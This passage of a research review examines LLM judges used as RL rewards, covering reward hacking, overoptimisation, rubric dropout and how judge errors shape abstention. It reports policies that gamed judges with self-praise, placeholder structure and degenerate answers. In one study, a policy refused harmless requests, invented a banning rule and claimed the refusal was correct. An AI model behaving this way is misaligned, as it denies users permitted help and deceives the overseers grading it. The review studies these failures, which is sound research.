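Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers contain a stock phrase, and the judge scores each of them 0.5 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In an evaluation, this raises the model's average by 0.005, which is too little to notice. In GRPO, if one of eight otherwise equal answers contains the phrase, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. Each such update makes the phrase more common. If the phrase spreads to every answer, the average is 0.5 too high, even though the judge hasn't changed.

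Noise doesn't build up in the same way, because a random error isn't tied to any feature that the policy could repeat.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors by judges that only accept or reject answers. It finds that the average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is proportional to Youden's J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. A judge that accepts 80 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, so its rewards separate right from wrong about half as strongly as a perfect judge's would. Training moves the model towards right answers if J is positive and towards wrong ones if J is negative.

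Experiments broadly support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, added random errors to the rewards for programming tasks. When they raised both error rates from 5 to 30 percent, the policy's best score fell only from 0.892 to 0.869, though each figure comes from a single run.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes two models of similar size that responded very differently to reversed rewards. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72 percent on a maths test after training with rewards reversed on 40 percent of the questions, compared with 76 percent after training without errors. A Llama model collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30 percent of the questions, although J is 0.4 at that error rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. Slower learning also produces a worse final model if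 the developer has a fixed budget.

### Errors that the policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on what the policy writes. They trained small models on sums with decimals, where a program can always compute the right answer, and added known faults to the checker.

Rejecting correct answers in a particular format only delayed learning, because the policy stopped using that format. Accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 percent by about step 50, so almost every answer earned full reward and learning stalled.

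In other runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6 percent with a correct checker, 64.3 percent when the word was a harmless opening, and 0.6 percent when it was associated with computer code. The policy could put the opening word before correct working, but the code-related word led it to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary result, and it lost the ability to do the sums.

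A judge's initial error rate poorly predicts how much its errors will harm training. Egashira and colleagues found an error pattern that caused collapse when it covered only one side of the right answer but a plateau when it covered both, even though covering both sides produces more errors. This may be because the one-sided version rewards a policy for moving away from the right answer.

A judge's error rate can also change as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free judge that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one.

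### Overoptimisation

Researchers studied this problem in trained reward models before prompted judges became common as rewards. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed reward model instead of human annotators as the gold standard, and optimised policies against other reward models that served as proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The researchers could predict the peak gold score from the size of the proxy model.

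*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the early rise as proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. It adds that later work found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model to exploit.

### Biases added on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows the true reward, and a judge's biases are hard to separate. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own. One judge graded each answer with a rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The policy trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the score without the bonus.

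Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, following instructions (VerInstruct) and answering health questions (HealthBench). The bonus rewarded one of four features, which were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or praise of the answer within the answer. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of task and feature. They dated its onset to the step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

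| Task | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appears in successful and unsuccessful answers. A value below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful answers. Hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher, presumably because training for real quality also made the feature more common. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, so the policy took much longer to adopt it. There are only six cases, but this pattern holds within each task.

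Self-praise did the most harm once the policy learned it. The policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. The bonuses for words and blessings left small gains over the untrained model, so a policy can exploit a bias and still improve somewhat.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent to look for hacking in the training logs without seeing the separate scores. Its estimates of when the hacking began were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single answer with a friendly blessing looks normal, and the problem becomes obvious only when someone compares early answers with late ones.

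The experiment clearly shows what a known bias can do, but it used a large bonus (0.5) and only one small policy, and the "clean" score came from a language model with its own biases.

### A training judge and a stronger judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, looked for reward hacking without adding any bias. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's grade was the gold score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, too much to grade every training answer.

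In the medical run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the gold score and GPT-4o-mini's score both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak.

Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors favoured the policy. At step 600 of the medical run, the two judges disagreed on 44 percent of all criteria. GPT-4o-mini was more generous on 41.5 percent and stricter on 2.5 percent. Answers from late in training were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfy criteria about structure without adding much content.

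A constant difference in strictness between the judges can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors could have changed as the policy changed, but the answers also became emptier, so a real decline in quality is more likely. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in both training and the HealthBench test, so their design would miss this kind of divergence.

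Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at every step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns points only on the steps that keep that criterion, while an answer that is better in many ways scores well under most selections of criteria. The table shows the results for the largest model with about half the criteria removed.

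| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, dropout | Science, full rubric | Science, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gold score (%) | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 (%) | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Average gap between judges (points) | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline, but the gold score in science still fell 16 points from its peak. Removing 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than using the full rubric, probably because too little of the standard remained.

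Rubrics often contain several versions of the same requirement, which makes removing criteria at random less effective. If three criteria all reward a tidy structure and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping similar criteria and removing each group together, which raised the average gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

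The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every result comes from one training run. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical model, where ordinary dropout scored 26.2 percent in the first run and 23.1 percent in the repeat. The full rubric scored 23.2 percent, so the repeat showed no benefit from dropout. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing.

Stopping early may work better than dropout. Without dropout, gold scores peaked above the averages that dropout maintained later in training, by 10 points in science. A developer who can occasionally check scores with a stronger judge could keep a checkpoint near the peak, although choosing the best of many noisy scores makes the peak look somewhat higher than it is.

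Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training with a stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation in medicine and science but didn't eliminate it. Even with stronger judges, training made answers more complete but less factually correct, less concise and worse overall when evaluators graded them without the rubric. The rubric is therefore part of the problem. *RubricArmor* gives the example of an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and earns full marks because the rubric covers only the name of the capital.

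### Reasoning judges and a misleading gold score

Judges that reason before giving a verdict are usually more accurate, so they might also provide better rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), using gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used those judges to train policies on general instructions.

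Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the problem and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model and rubrics written by the gold judge also failed to prevent it.

By contrast, policies trained with the best reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from the gold judge, even though these judges had looked little better than the others before training. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa.

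| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Did the gold score reveal hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 0.85 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | no |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | no |

Agreement on a fixed set of answers didn't predict what happened in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the gold score of the policy trained against it collapsed.

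When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising gold scores, they found that the policies had learned to mislead the gold judge too. In all 100 examples they inspected from a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, the policy refused a harmless request, invented a rule that banned it, and claimed in an added note that the refusal was correct. These refusals earned points because of the false rule and the note, though a policy can also learn to refuse from a cautious judge. Warnings in the gold judge's prompt didn't stop it from rewarding these answers.

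The trick also worked on a different judge with different instructions. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave this policy 89.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 85.2 percent. A similar policy, trained on pairwise comparisons, scored 86.2 percent on the benchmark's hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8.

These judges are old, and current ones might reject such answers. But the study gives a reason to doubt that a policy has improved just because a stronger judge's score went up. A falling gold score, as in the dropout study, is better evidence of hacking than a rising one is of quality. In either case, people need to read some of the answers.

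### Which flaw the policy exploits first

A judge may have many flaws, and training won't exploit all of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of degenerate answer, meaning answers with no real mathematical work, such as meaningless text or a bare claim to be correct. For each kind, they calculated its exposure before training:

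exposure = answers per step × share of answers showing the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the expected number of rewarded answers that contain it in one training step. In one run with 256 answers per step, the policy produced one pattern in 2.13 percent of answers and the judge accepted 61 percent of those, for an exposure of 3.3. The policy produced another pattern in only 0.59 percent of answers and the judge accepted 90 percent of those, for an exposure of about 1.4. Training exploited the more common pattern first, although the judge was better at rejecting it.

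The policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and seven judges checked its answers to maths questions against a reference answer. The policy almost never produced the patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added the patterns to its earlier fine-tuning data at different rates. This also let them vary how common a pattern was independently of how often the judge accepted it.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. The false-positive rate alone correctly predicted which pattern would do so in six of those runs, and the policy's tendency to produce the pattern did in two. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs, and those with higher exposure took hold sooner. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different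 predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

Fixing one flaw may achieve little if another has almost as much exposure. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had emerged first in two earlier runs, a different one took over with a delay of only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure predicts only which pattern emerges first. Once that pattern fills most of a group, its advantage shrinks, and another that the judge accepts even more often can replace it.

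### Why exploitation happened on hard questions

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard questions, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred on questions it had solved five to seven times. GRPO helps explain the difference. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the judge accepts a share q of a group's answers, then

advantage of an accepted answer = √((1 − q) ÷ q)

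A degenerate answer has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, and 0.58 if the judge also accepts five good answers. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, the advantage of an accepted degenerate answer was about 2.6 times as large on hard questions as on easy ones.

Rejected answers matter too. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20 percent of all answers to hard questions and 65 percent of those to easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 60 percent of the time therefore does much better than the average answer to a hard question, so training reinforces it. On easy questions it does slightly worse than average, and training discourages it. (The hard and easy questions also came from partly different sources, which could account for some of the difference.)

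A judge's errors are easier to exploit on specialised tasks. A policy that seldom answers correctly produces few good answers to compete with the ones that exploit those errors, and *No Free Labels* found that judges without a reference answer did worst on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

### Accuracy on ordinary answers

One of the judges was a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned to compare maths answers. Its accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers was 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the original model. But when trained on hard questions, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original model in only one. The verifier accepted two of the degenerate patterns on 63 and 61 percent of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13 and 37 percent. Fine-tuning had made the verifier better at grading ordinary answers but worse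 at rejecting degenerate ones, and a test on ordinary answers can't detect that weakness.

Specialisation doesn't always have this effect. Another dedicated verifier, xVerify, has only half a billion parameters and an accuracy of 0.985. It accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4 percent of problems, and training never exploited it.

### What small models and planted flaws leave open

The added patterns made up about a quarter of the policy's fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would normally have. Without them, only 19 of 174,760 answers matched any of the patterns, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The experiment therefore shows which flaw the policy exploits first when it can readily exploit several, but not how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

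Training can also exploit errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which 5 of 10 training runs against an accept-or-reject judge collapsed on maths, mostly into empty answers. A larger policy might also discover patterns that aren't among the 14.

Some newer judges no longer have these particular weaknesses. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each degenerate pattern on at most 1.5 percent of problems, although Qwen3.6-35B still accepted one of them on 85 percent.

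In law or medicine, the more likely danger is a confident mistake, as in the debt example, and such mistakes can be common from the start. If 10 percent of 256 answers confidently gave the wrong limitation period and the judge accepted half of them, the exposure would be 12.8, far above the level at which exploitation began in the maths runs. Lyu and colleagues didn't test errors of this kind, so that threshold may not apply to them.

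## What the trained model takes from its judge

Once a model is in use, it mostly answers questions it never trained on, and no judge grades its answers. The judge's errors and knowledge then matter only if the model carries them over to new questions.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested this in 814 training runs. They trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected reward only when the grader was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. A typical run trained the model with GRPO on 750 questions, showing it each one about five times, and then tested it on about 750 others.

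The graders included an answer key and several open judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters. The judges saw no reference answer. Each judge gave the probability that an answer was correct and accepted answers above a threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted 70 to 80 percent of the answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer nearly everything, so Yue and Vance also tried stricter thresholds. At the strictest, a judge accepted only 35 percent of the untrained policy's answers.

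A judge that strict has to reject many right answers. On one of the datasets, 83 percent of Llama's answers were right before training. A judge that accepts 35 percent of all those answers must reject at least 58 percent of the right ones (1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.83), even if it accepts no wrong ones. The judge's own probabilities determine which right answers it rejects.

### Capitals of former states

Yue and Vance listed 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia and South Vietnam, and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day ones. After training with the strict Qwen3.5 judge, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98 percent of those 187 former-state capitals, but for only 1 percent of the present-day ones.

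Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic even though it gave the answer a 0.96 probability of being correct, because the threshold was about 0.98.

Llama had also retained the capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94 percent of the capitals it had refused to name.

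Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When an answer key rejected right answers at random, often enough that Llama abstained as much overall, Llama refused about half of the former-state capitals. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and changed only those twelve verdicts by hand. The table shows the share of known former-state capitals that each policy then refused. The strict copies accept 35 percent of answers, and the lenient copy accepts about as many as the answer key does.

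| Training answers rejected, out of twelve | Llama, strict copy (%) | Qwen2.5, strict copy (%) | Llama, lenient copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 85 | 41 | not tested |
| 8 | 91 | 81 | not tested |
| 12 | 97 | 76 | 90 |

Each figure averages only two or three runs, but the effect is far larger than the differences between runs. With the lenient copy, refusal rates were 0, 1 and 13 percent for the three runs that accepted all twelve answers, and 79, 93 and 100 percent for the three that rejected them.

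The policies also treated former and present-day states more differently than the judge did. The strict OLMo judge rejected 84 percent of Llama's right answers about former states and 46 percent of those about present-day states. The Llama policy it trained refused 89 percent of the time on former states and only 5 percent of the time on present-day states.

What the policies learn also depends on which other answers the grader rejects. When it rejected answers to whole kinds of question but none about capitals, the policies abstained on about 70 percent of new questions and still named nearly all the former-state capitals they knew. When its rejections were spread across capitals of every sort, Llama also refused to name many present-day capitals. The policies learned to treat former states differently only when the grader rejected answers about them and accepted most answers about other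 capitals.

### Why so few rejections had such a large effect

When Egashira and colleagues rejected right answers in one format, this only delayed learning, because the policy could switch to another format. A policy can't reword a question about Yugoslavia to avoid having a right answer rejected, and in Yue and Vance's runs it could always earn half a point by answering "I don't know".

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a more general explanation, based on maths problems. Each training step adds up the changes from many different questions, so errors largely cancel out unless they follow a common rule.

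They measured this by reversing some of an answer key's rewards and comparing the resulting update with the correct one using cosine similarity. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. With 20 percent of rewards reversed at random, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error. When a rule based on answer length chose the same share of rewards to reverse, the cosine fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31 percent, the cosine was slightly negative, meaning the update pointed slightly against the correct direction.

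The judge's rejections of former-state capitals also follow a common rule, and the policy can tell from the question when it applies. Wilson and colleagues didn't study abstention, though, so they don't show how few rejections it takes for a policy to stop answering a category of questions.

### How the loss stays hidden

The problem barely shows in accuracy and abstention rates. With the lenient copy, rejecting the twelve answers changed Llama's overall abstention rate from 8 to 6 percent and its reward, scored by the answer key, from 74.1 to 71.4 out of 100. Across all three datasets, policies trained with strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, and policies trained with random rejections refused 26.6 at the same abstention rate. The judges mainly concentrated refusals on certain kinds of question rather than adding more.

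A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because their errors were correlated. At the strict threshold, the panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The Qwen2.5 policy refused 85 percent of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 95 percent. The panel was better than its individual members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so a test of accuracy would have favoured it. A more lenient panel would have rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train with one.

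They suggest checking a judge before training by counting, for each kind of question, how often it rejects answers that the untrained model gives consistently. The check depends on how the questions are grouped. Of the ten kinds they counted for Llama, capitals had the lowest rejection rate, at 18 percent, because most of the training questions about capitals concerned familiar countries. Counting all capitals together would have missed the problem with questions about the capitals of former states.

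### How far the result extends

The loss depends on how strict the judge is. At the ordinary threshold, policies trained with the Qwen3.5 judge refused none of the questions about former-state capitals. At the intermediate threshold, where a judge accepts as many answers as the answer key does, Llama refused 42 percent when trained with the Qwen3.5 judge and 38 percent with the Mistral judge, but only 3 and 7 percent with the other two judges. Results also varied between runs, from 10 to 68 percent with the Qwen3.5 judge.

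The intermediate threshold is still a realistic choice. With the Qwen3.5 and Mistral judges, it gave Llama about the same true reward as the ordinary threshold and a third as many wrong answers. Another option is to keep the ordinary threshold and raise the reward for "I don't know". When that reward was 0.85, the policies kept nearly all the capitals under the Qwen3.5 judge, but the Qwen2.5 policy gave twice as many wrong answers as it did with an answer key.

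Yue and Vance found a second lost category, questions asking which country a place is in. The policies trained with strict judges refused 83 percent of new questions of this kind that Llama had reliably answered correctly, compared with 42 percent after training with random rejections and 3 percent after training with the answer key. This extra loss disappeared at the intermediate threshold.

These results all concern short factual answers from small models, and the transfer was weaker in models smaller than these two. Yue and Vance also looked at open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of those didn't cluster by category, so they didn't train a model on them. The equivalent risk in specialised work is that a judge might be slightly less confident about rare diseases or small jurisdictions, and a policy trained to abstain could then stop answering questions on those subjects, even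 ones it could answer correctly. Nobody has yet shown this happening with long answers.

### Single answers and the judge's knowledge

Verdicts on single answers had much less effect on new questions than on training questions. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, because the policy had memorised what that judge rewarded. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

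Yue and Vance calculated the same ratio for other errors, some from real judges and some that the researchers had planted in graders.

| What the grader did in training | Share of the effect that reached new questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Accepted wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 1 |
| Rejected answers to a random half of the questions of each kind | 4 |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges accepted less often | 9 |
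| Rejected right answers, as a strict judge does | 17–27 |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67 |
| Rejected most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77–87 |

A judge's error carries over to the policy if the policy can detect when the error applies, from the question or from the form of its own answer. Length is the clearest example. A Berkeley study of rubric rewards, *Judging the Judges* (not the length-bias study of the same name), trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. After training, 97 percent of the model's answers to new medical questions reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4 percent.

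The grader's correct verdicts on single answers didn't carry over well to the trained policy either. A policy that had learned from a knowledgeable grader which of its answers to trust should beat a simple rule applied to the untrained model. The rule samples 32 answers to each question and abstains on the questions where those answers agree least, matching the trained policy's abstention rate.

On a 100-point scale, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule. Those trained with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference answer scored 1.0 above, but both of these differences could be due to chance. Training had mostly taught the policies to do in one attempt what they could already do by comparing 32 attempts.

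Training corrected some answers and made others wrong, even when the grader had no outside knowledge. Compared with that grader, the three knowledgeable graders added 0.4 to 1.2 points, or about one more corrected answer in a hundred.

Trivia may be an extreme case, because learning one country's capital doesn't help with another's, while a method for solving one maths problem can help with the next. In the maths experiments by Wilson and colleagues, the answer key helped much more. After 20 training steps, the majority answer of a model trained with the answer key was right on 84.5 percent of a set of new problems, compared with 77.2 percent for a model trained on its own majority answers. Legal and clinical work needs both facts and methods, so the benefit of a judge's knowledge there probably falls between the trivia and maths results.

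### Using the policy's own vote as the reward

If a policy applies so little of a grader's knowledge to new questions, it might learn when to abstain without a judge. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, that answer became the question's answer key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

This self-vote needs no labels and no judge. Across two policies and three datasets, it scored on average 0.2 points below the real answer key, with a margin of error of about one point. Under the self-vote, Qwen2.5 refused 9 percent of the former-state capitals it had known and Llama refused 11 percent, compared with 82 and 98 percent under the strict Qwen3.5 judge.

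The self-vote looks better against the answer key than it should because the key was faulty on one dataset, NQ-open, where it rejected more than a third of the right answers because their wording didn't match. Four of the six Qwen2.5 runs with that key ended with the policy answering "I don't know" to every question. On the other two datasets, the self-vote trailed the answer key by an average of 1.2 points. Better graders also beat the self-vote across the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 2.0 points and the judge with the reference answer by 3.1.

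The self-vote works badly when a model is consistently wrong. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5's answers with 20 to 25 matching samples were right only 47 percent of the time. Rewarding them taught the policy to answer too often, and it scored 3.4 points below a policy trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled questions to find the right threshold, and even 100 labels gave only a rough estimate.

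The results can be much worse without the option to abstain. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small model whose majority answers to competition maths problems were nearly all wrong. Training on them made the model's answers more alike and reduced its accuracy to zero. The most extreme case mentioned in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) is a model that gives the same answer to every problem. Yue and Vance avoided some of this danger by fixing the votes before training and penalising drift from the original model.

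Voting also works only if a program can match the answers to each other. Thirty-two legal opinions may reach the same conclusion for different reasons, and someone would still have to decide which differences matter.

### When more accurate judgments don't train better policies

Much of a judge's knowledge is lost in training, so a more accurate judge won't necessarily produce a better policy. In the comparison of judge formats described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that ratings from 0 to 10 tended to train better policies than True/False verdicts, even though the ratings weren't consistently more accurate.

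With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings were less accurate than True/False verdicts in all four settings, but training on ratings produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings were more accurate in three of four settings, but training on ratings produced better policies in only three of eight comparisons.

The two accuracy figures aren't quite comparable, though. A True/False verdict is scored as right or wrong, while a rating loses a tenth of a point for each step it is from the average rating of the three models that supplied the gold labels.

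Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ratings producing fewer ties. In their example, eight answers to one question earn rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The six answers with 0.8 form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so 53.6 percent of the pairs are tied. GRPO gives each of those six answers an advantage of +0.47, the answer with 0.6 an advantage of −0.28, and the answer with 0 an advantage of −2.56. The policy learns to avoid the worst answer but can't learn which of the six is best.

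If one criterion is whether the answer explains when to see a doctor, a judge might mark both a brief mention and a full explanation as True, while ratings of 6 and 9 would distinguish them. Ratings help only if the judge puts the answers in the right order more often than not.

Ties can't be the whole explanation. In one medical setting, asking GPT-OSS-20B for a verdict without a critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35 to 69 percent, and the share of questions on which all eight answers had the same reward from 6 to 39 percent. But the resulting policy scored just as well on both medical tests.

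*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved a related result for reward models in general. Accuracy depends only on whether a reward model ranks answers correctly, but training speed also depends on how far apart it scores them. In the paper's experiments, a reward model that ordered every pair correctly but gave similar scores trained a policy more slowly than models that ordered only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's own answers correctly. But with longer training, the less accurate models stopped helping sooner and could lead to reward hacking.

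Unlike GRPO, the algorithm in their main experiments doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, so small differences between scores slow its training more. For GRPO, exact ties matter more.

*Judging the Judges* also found that the best judge to train with can differ by subject. It trained the same policy with each of five judges, using identical rubrics. Training raised the policy's HealthBench score from 25.7 percent to between 29.6 and 33.9 percent, depending on the judge. GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, produced the best policy, just ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1 at 33.8 percent. GPT-4o-mini also graded this test, but another model gave similar rankings. On science questions with an answer key, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the worst of the five policies, which scored 34.5 percent compared with 40.6 percent for the best.

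Averaging the scores of two judges didn't beat the better one. Excluding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed raised the HealthBench score of one pair from 30.7 to 34.7 percent. The size of that gain is doubtful, because a slightly different cut-off for disagreement in a smaller test lowered the score by 5.7 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the five judges.

A judge can be more useful on new questions if it remains available to choose between answers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an untrained policy wrote several answers and a judge picked one. Choosing from four answers raised the average score by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale, and choosing from 40 raised it by 17.2. However, the judge needed a rubric for every question, and a developer seldom has one for a question a user has just asked.

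## Evaluators trained for one domain

If a general judge isn't precise enough for a task, a developer can train an evaluator for that task alone. A dedicated evaluator can be small and need little compute, and it can be trained on standards that a general judge applies badly. But the developer has to collect labelled examples, can't change the standard just by editing a prompt, and has to check that the evaluator still works when the questions or answers change.

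### How developers build one

The developer gathers questions from the domain, has several models answer them, and records which answer in each pair is better. The developer then fine-tunes a language model to predict these preferences.

An evaluator that outputs a single score usually learns through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that A is better = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

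If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50 percent, and if A leads by 2 points, it is 88 percent. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the preferred answer in each pair. After training, the model can score one answer at a time, which suits GRPO. A developer can instead train the model to write a verdict, as a general judge does.

The developer then tests the evaluator on questions that weren't in its training data and on answers from newer models. An evaluator that has memorised the right answers to its training questions may fail on other questions. One that has learned the typical mistakes of weak models may also miss the mistakes that stronger models make.

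Experts seldom write all the labels. A general judge often supplies them, using information that the new evaluator won't have. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2 score six answers to each Chinese legal question against a reference answer, then paired the best answer with the worst. A small model trained on these pairs can learn from judgments that relied on the reference, but it also learns GPT-5.2's mistakes.

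### Answers that have to match the documents

Training an evaluator for one domain works well when the task has its own rules for a good answer. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a program finds documents relevant to a question and a model answers from them. The model should stick to the documents and say so if they don't contain the answer.

In *RAGferee* (2025), Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues turned an existing question-answering dataset into preference pairs for this task. They selected 50,000 questions and had models from seven families answer them. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, labelled whether each answer addressed the question and agreed with the documents. In most pairs, the preferred answer did both and the rejected one failed at least one test. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents lacked the answer, and the preferred response acknowledged this.

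The team trained scoring models with 7 to 24 billion parameters on 4,000 pairs. On ContextualJudgeBench, a test of 2,000 pairs, the largest model chose correctly 75.2 percent of the time. The best general reward model, a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7 percent.

| What the better response does | RAGferee 24B (%) | Skywork 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Declines when the documents lack the answer | 81.6 | 23.2 |
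| Answers a question concisely | 76.5 | 43.5 |
| Summarises faithfully | 75.6 | 61.2 |
| Answers a question faithfully | 87.2 | 76.8 |
| Summarises concisely | 57.0 | 49.6 |
| Answers when the documents allow it | 92.4 | 88.8 |
| Answers a question completely | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Summarises completely | 65.3 | 69.7 |

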